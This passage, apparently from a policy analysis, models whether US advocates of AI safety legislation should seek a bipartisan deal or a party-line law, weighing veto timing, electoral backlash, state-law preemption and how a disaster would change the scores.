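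But trying one route first can hurt the other's chances. Long talks might cool Democrats' interest or exhaust the bill's best sponsors. With the other inputs unchanged, trying for a deal first would still be better than waiting for a party-line law, unless failed talks cut the chance of passing that law later from 35% to below about 16%. Starting with a party fight looks worse because Trump can veto bills until 2029. Democrats would give up Republican votes they need in 2027 for a law they could not pass for two years. That trade might make sense if the fight helped them win the election or built enough support to matter afterwards.

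The party that owns the issue may also lose. In the model, the party-line route is worth zero when that happens, but the real result could be worse. If Democrats spent two years campaigning on AI safety and a Republican won in 2028, the new president might see any safety law as a concession to them. Advocates would then have lost the bipartisan route as well, possibly until 2033.

Besides repealing a law, a hostile majority could also override the states' AI laws and put nothing in their place. Suppose it did so in 2037, leaving the country 0.2 a year worse off than if Congress had never acted. Four years of that would lower the party-line score by 0.8 to 1.16, below the bipartisan law's 1.30. If the party fight itself caused the backlash, the country could suffer this loss even if the party-line law had never passed.

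A disaster could change all of these estimates. Herd compares the current lack of action with January 2020, when few people expected governments to respond to Covid as they soon did. If a disaster raised the chance of passage to 90% on both routes and nothing else changed, the party-line law would score 5.04 through 2040 and the bipartisan law 4.68. But a frightened Congress would probably also agree on a stronger law. At a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the bipartisan law would score 5.85, higher than the party-line law.
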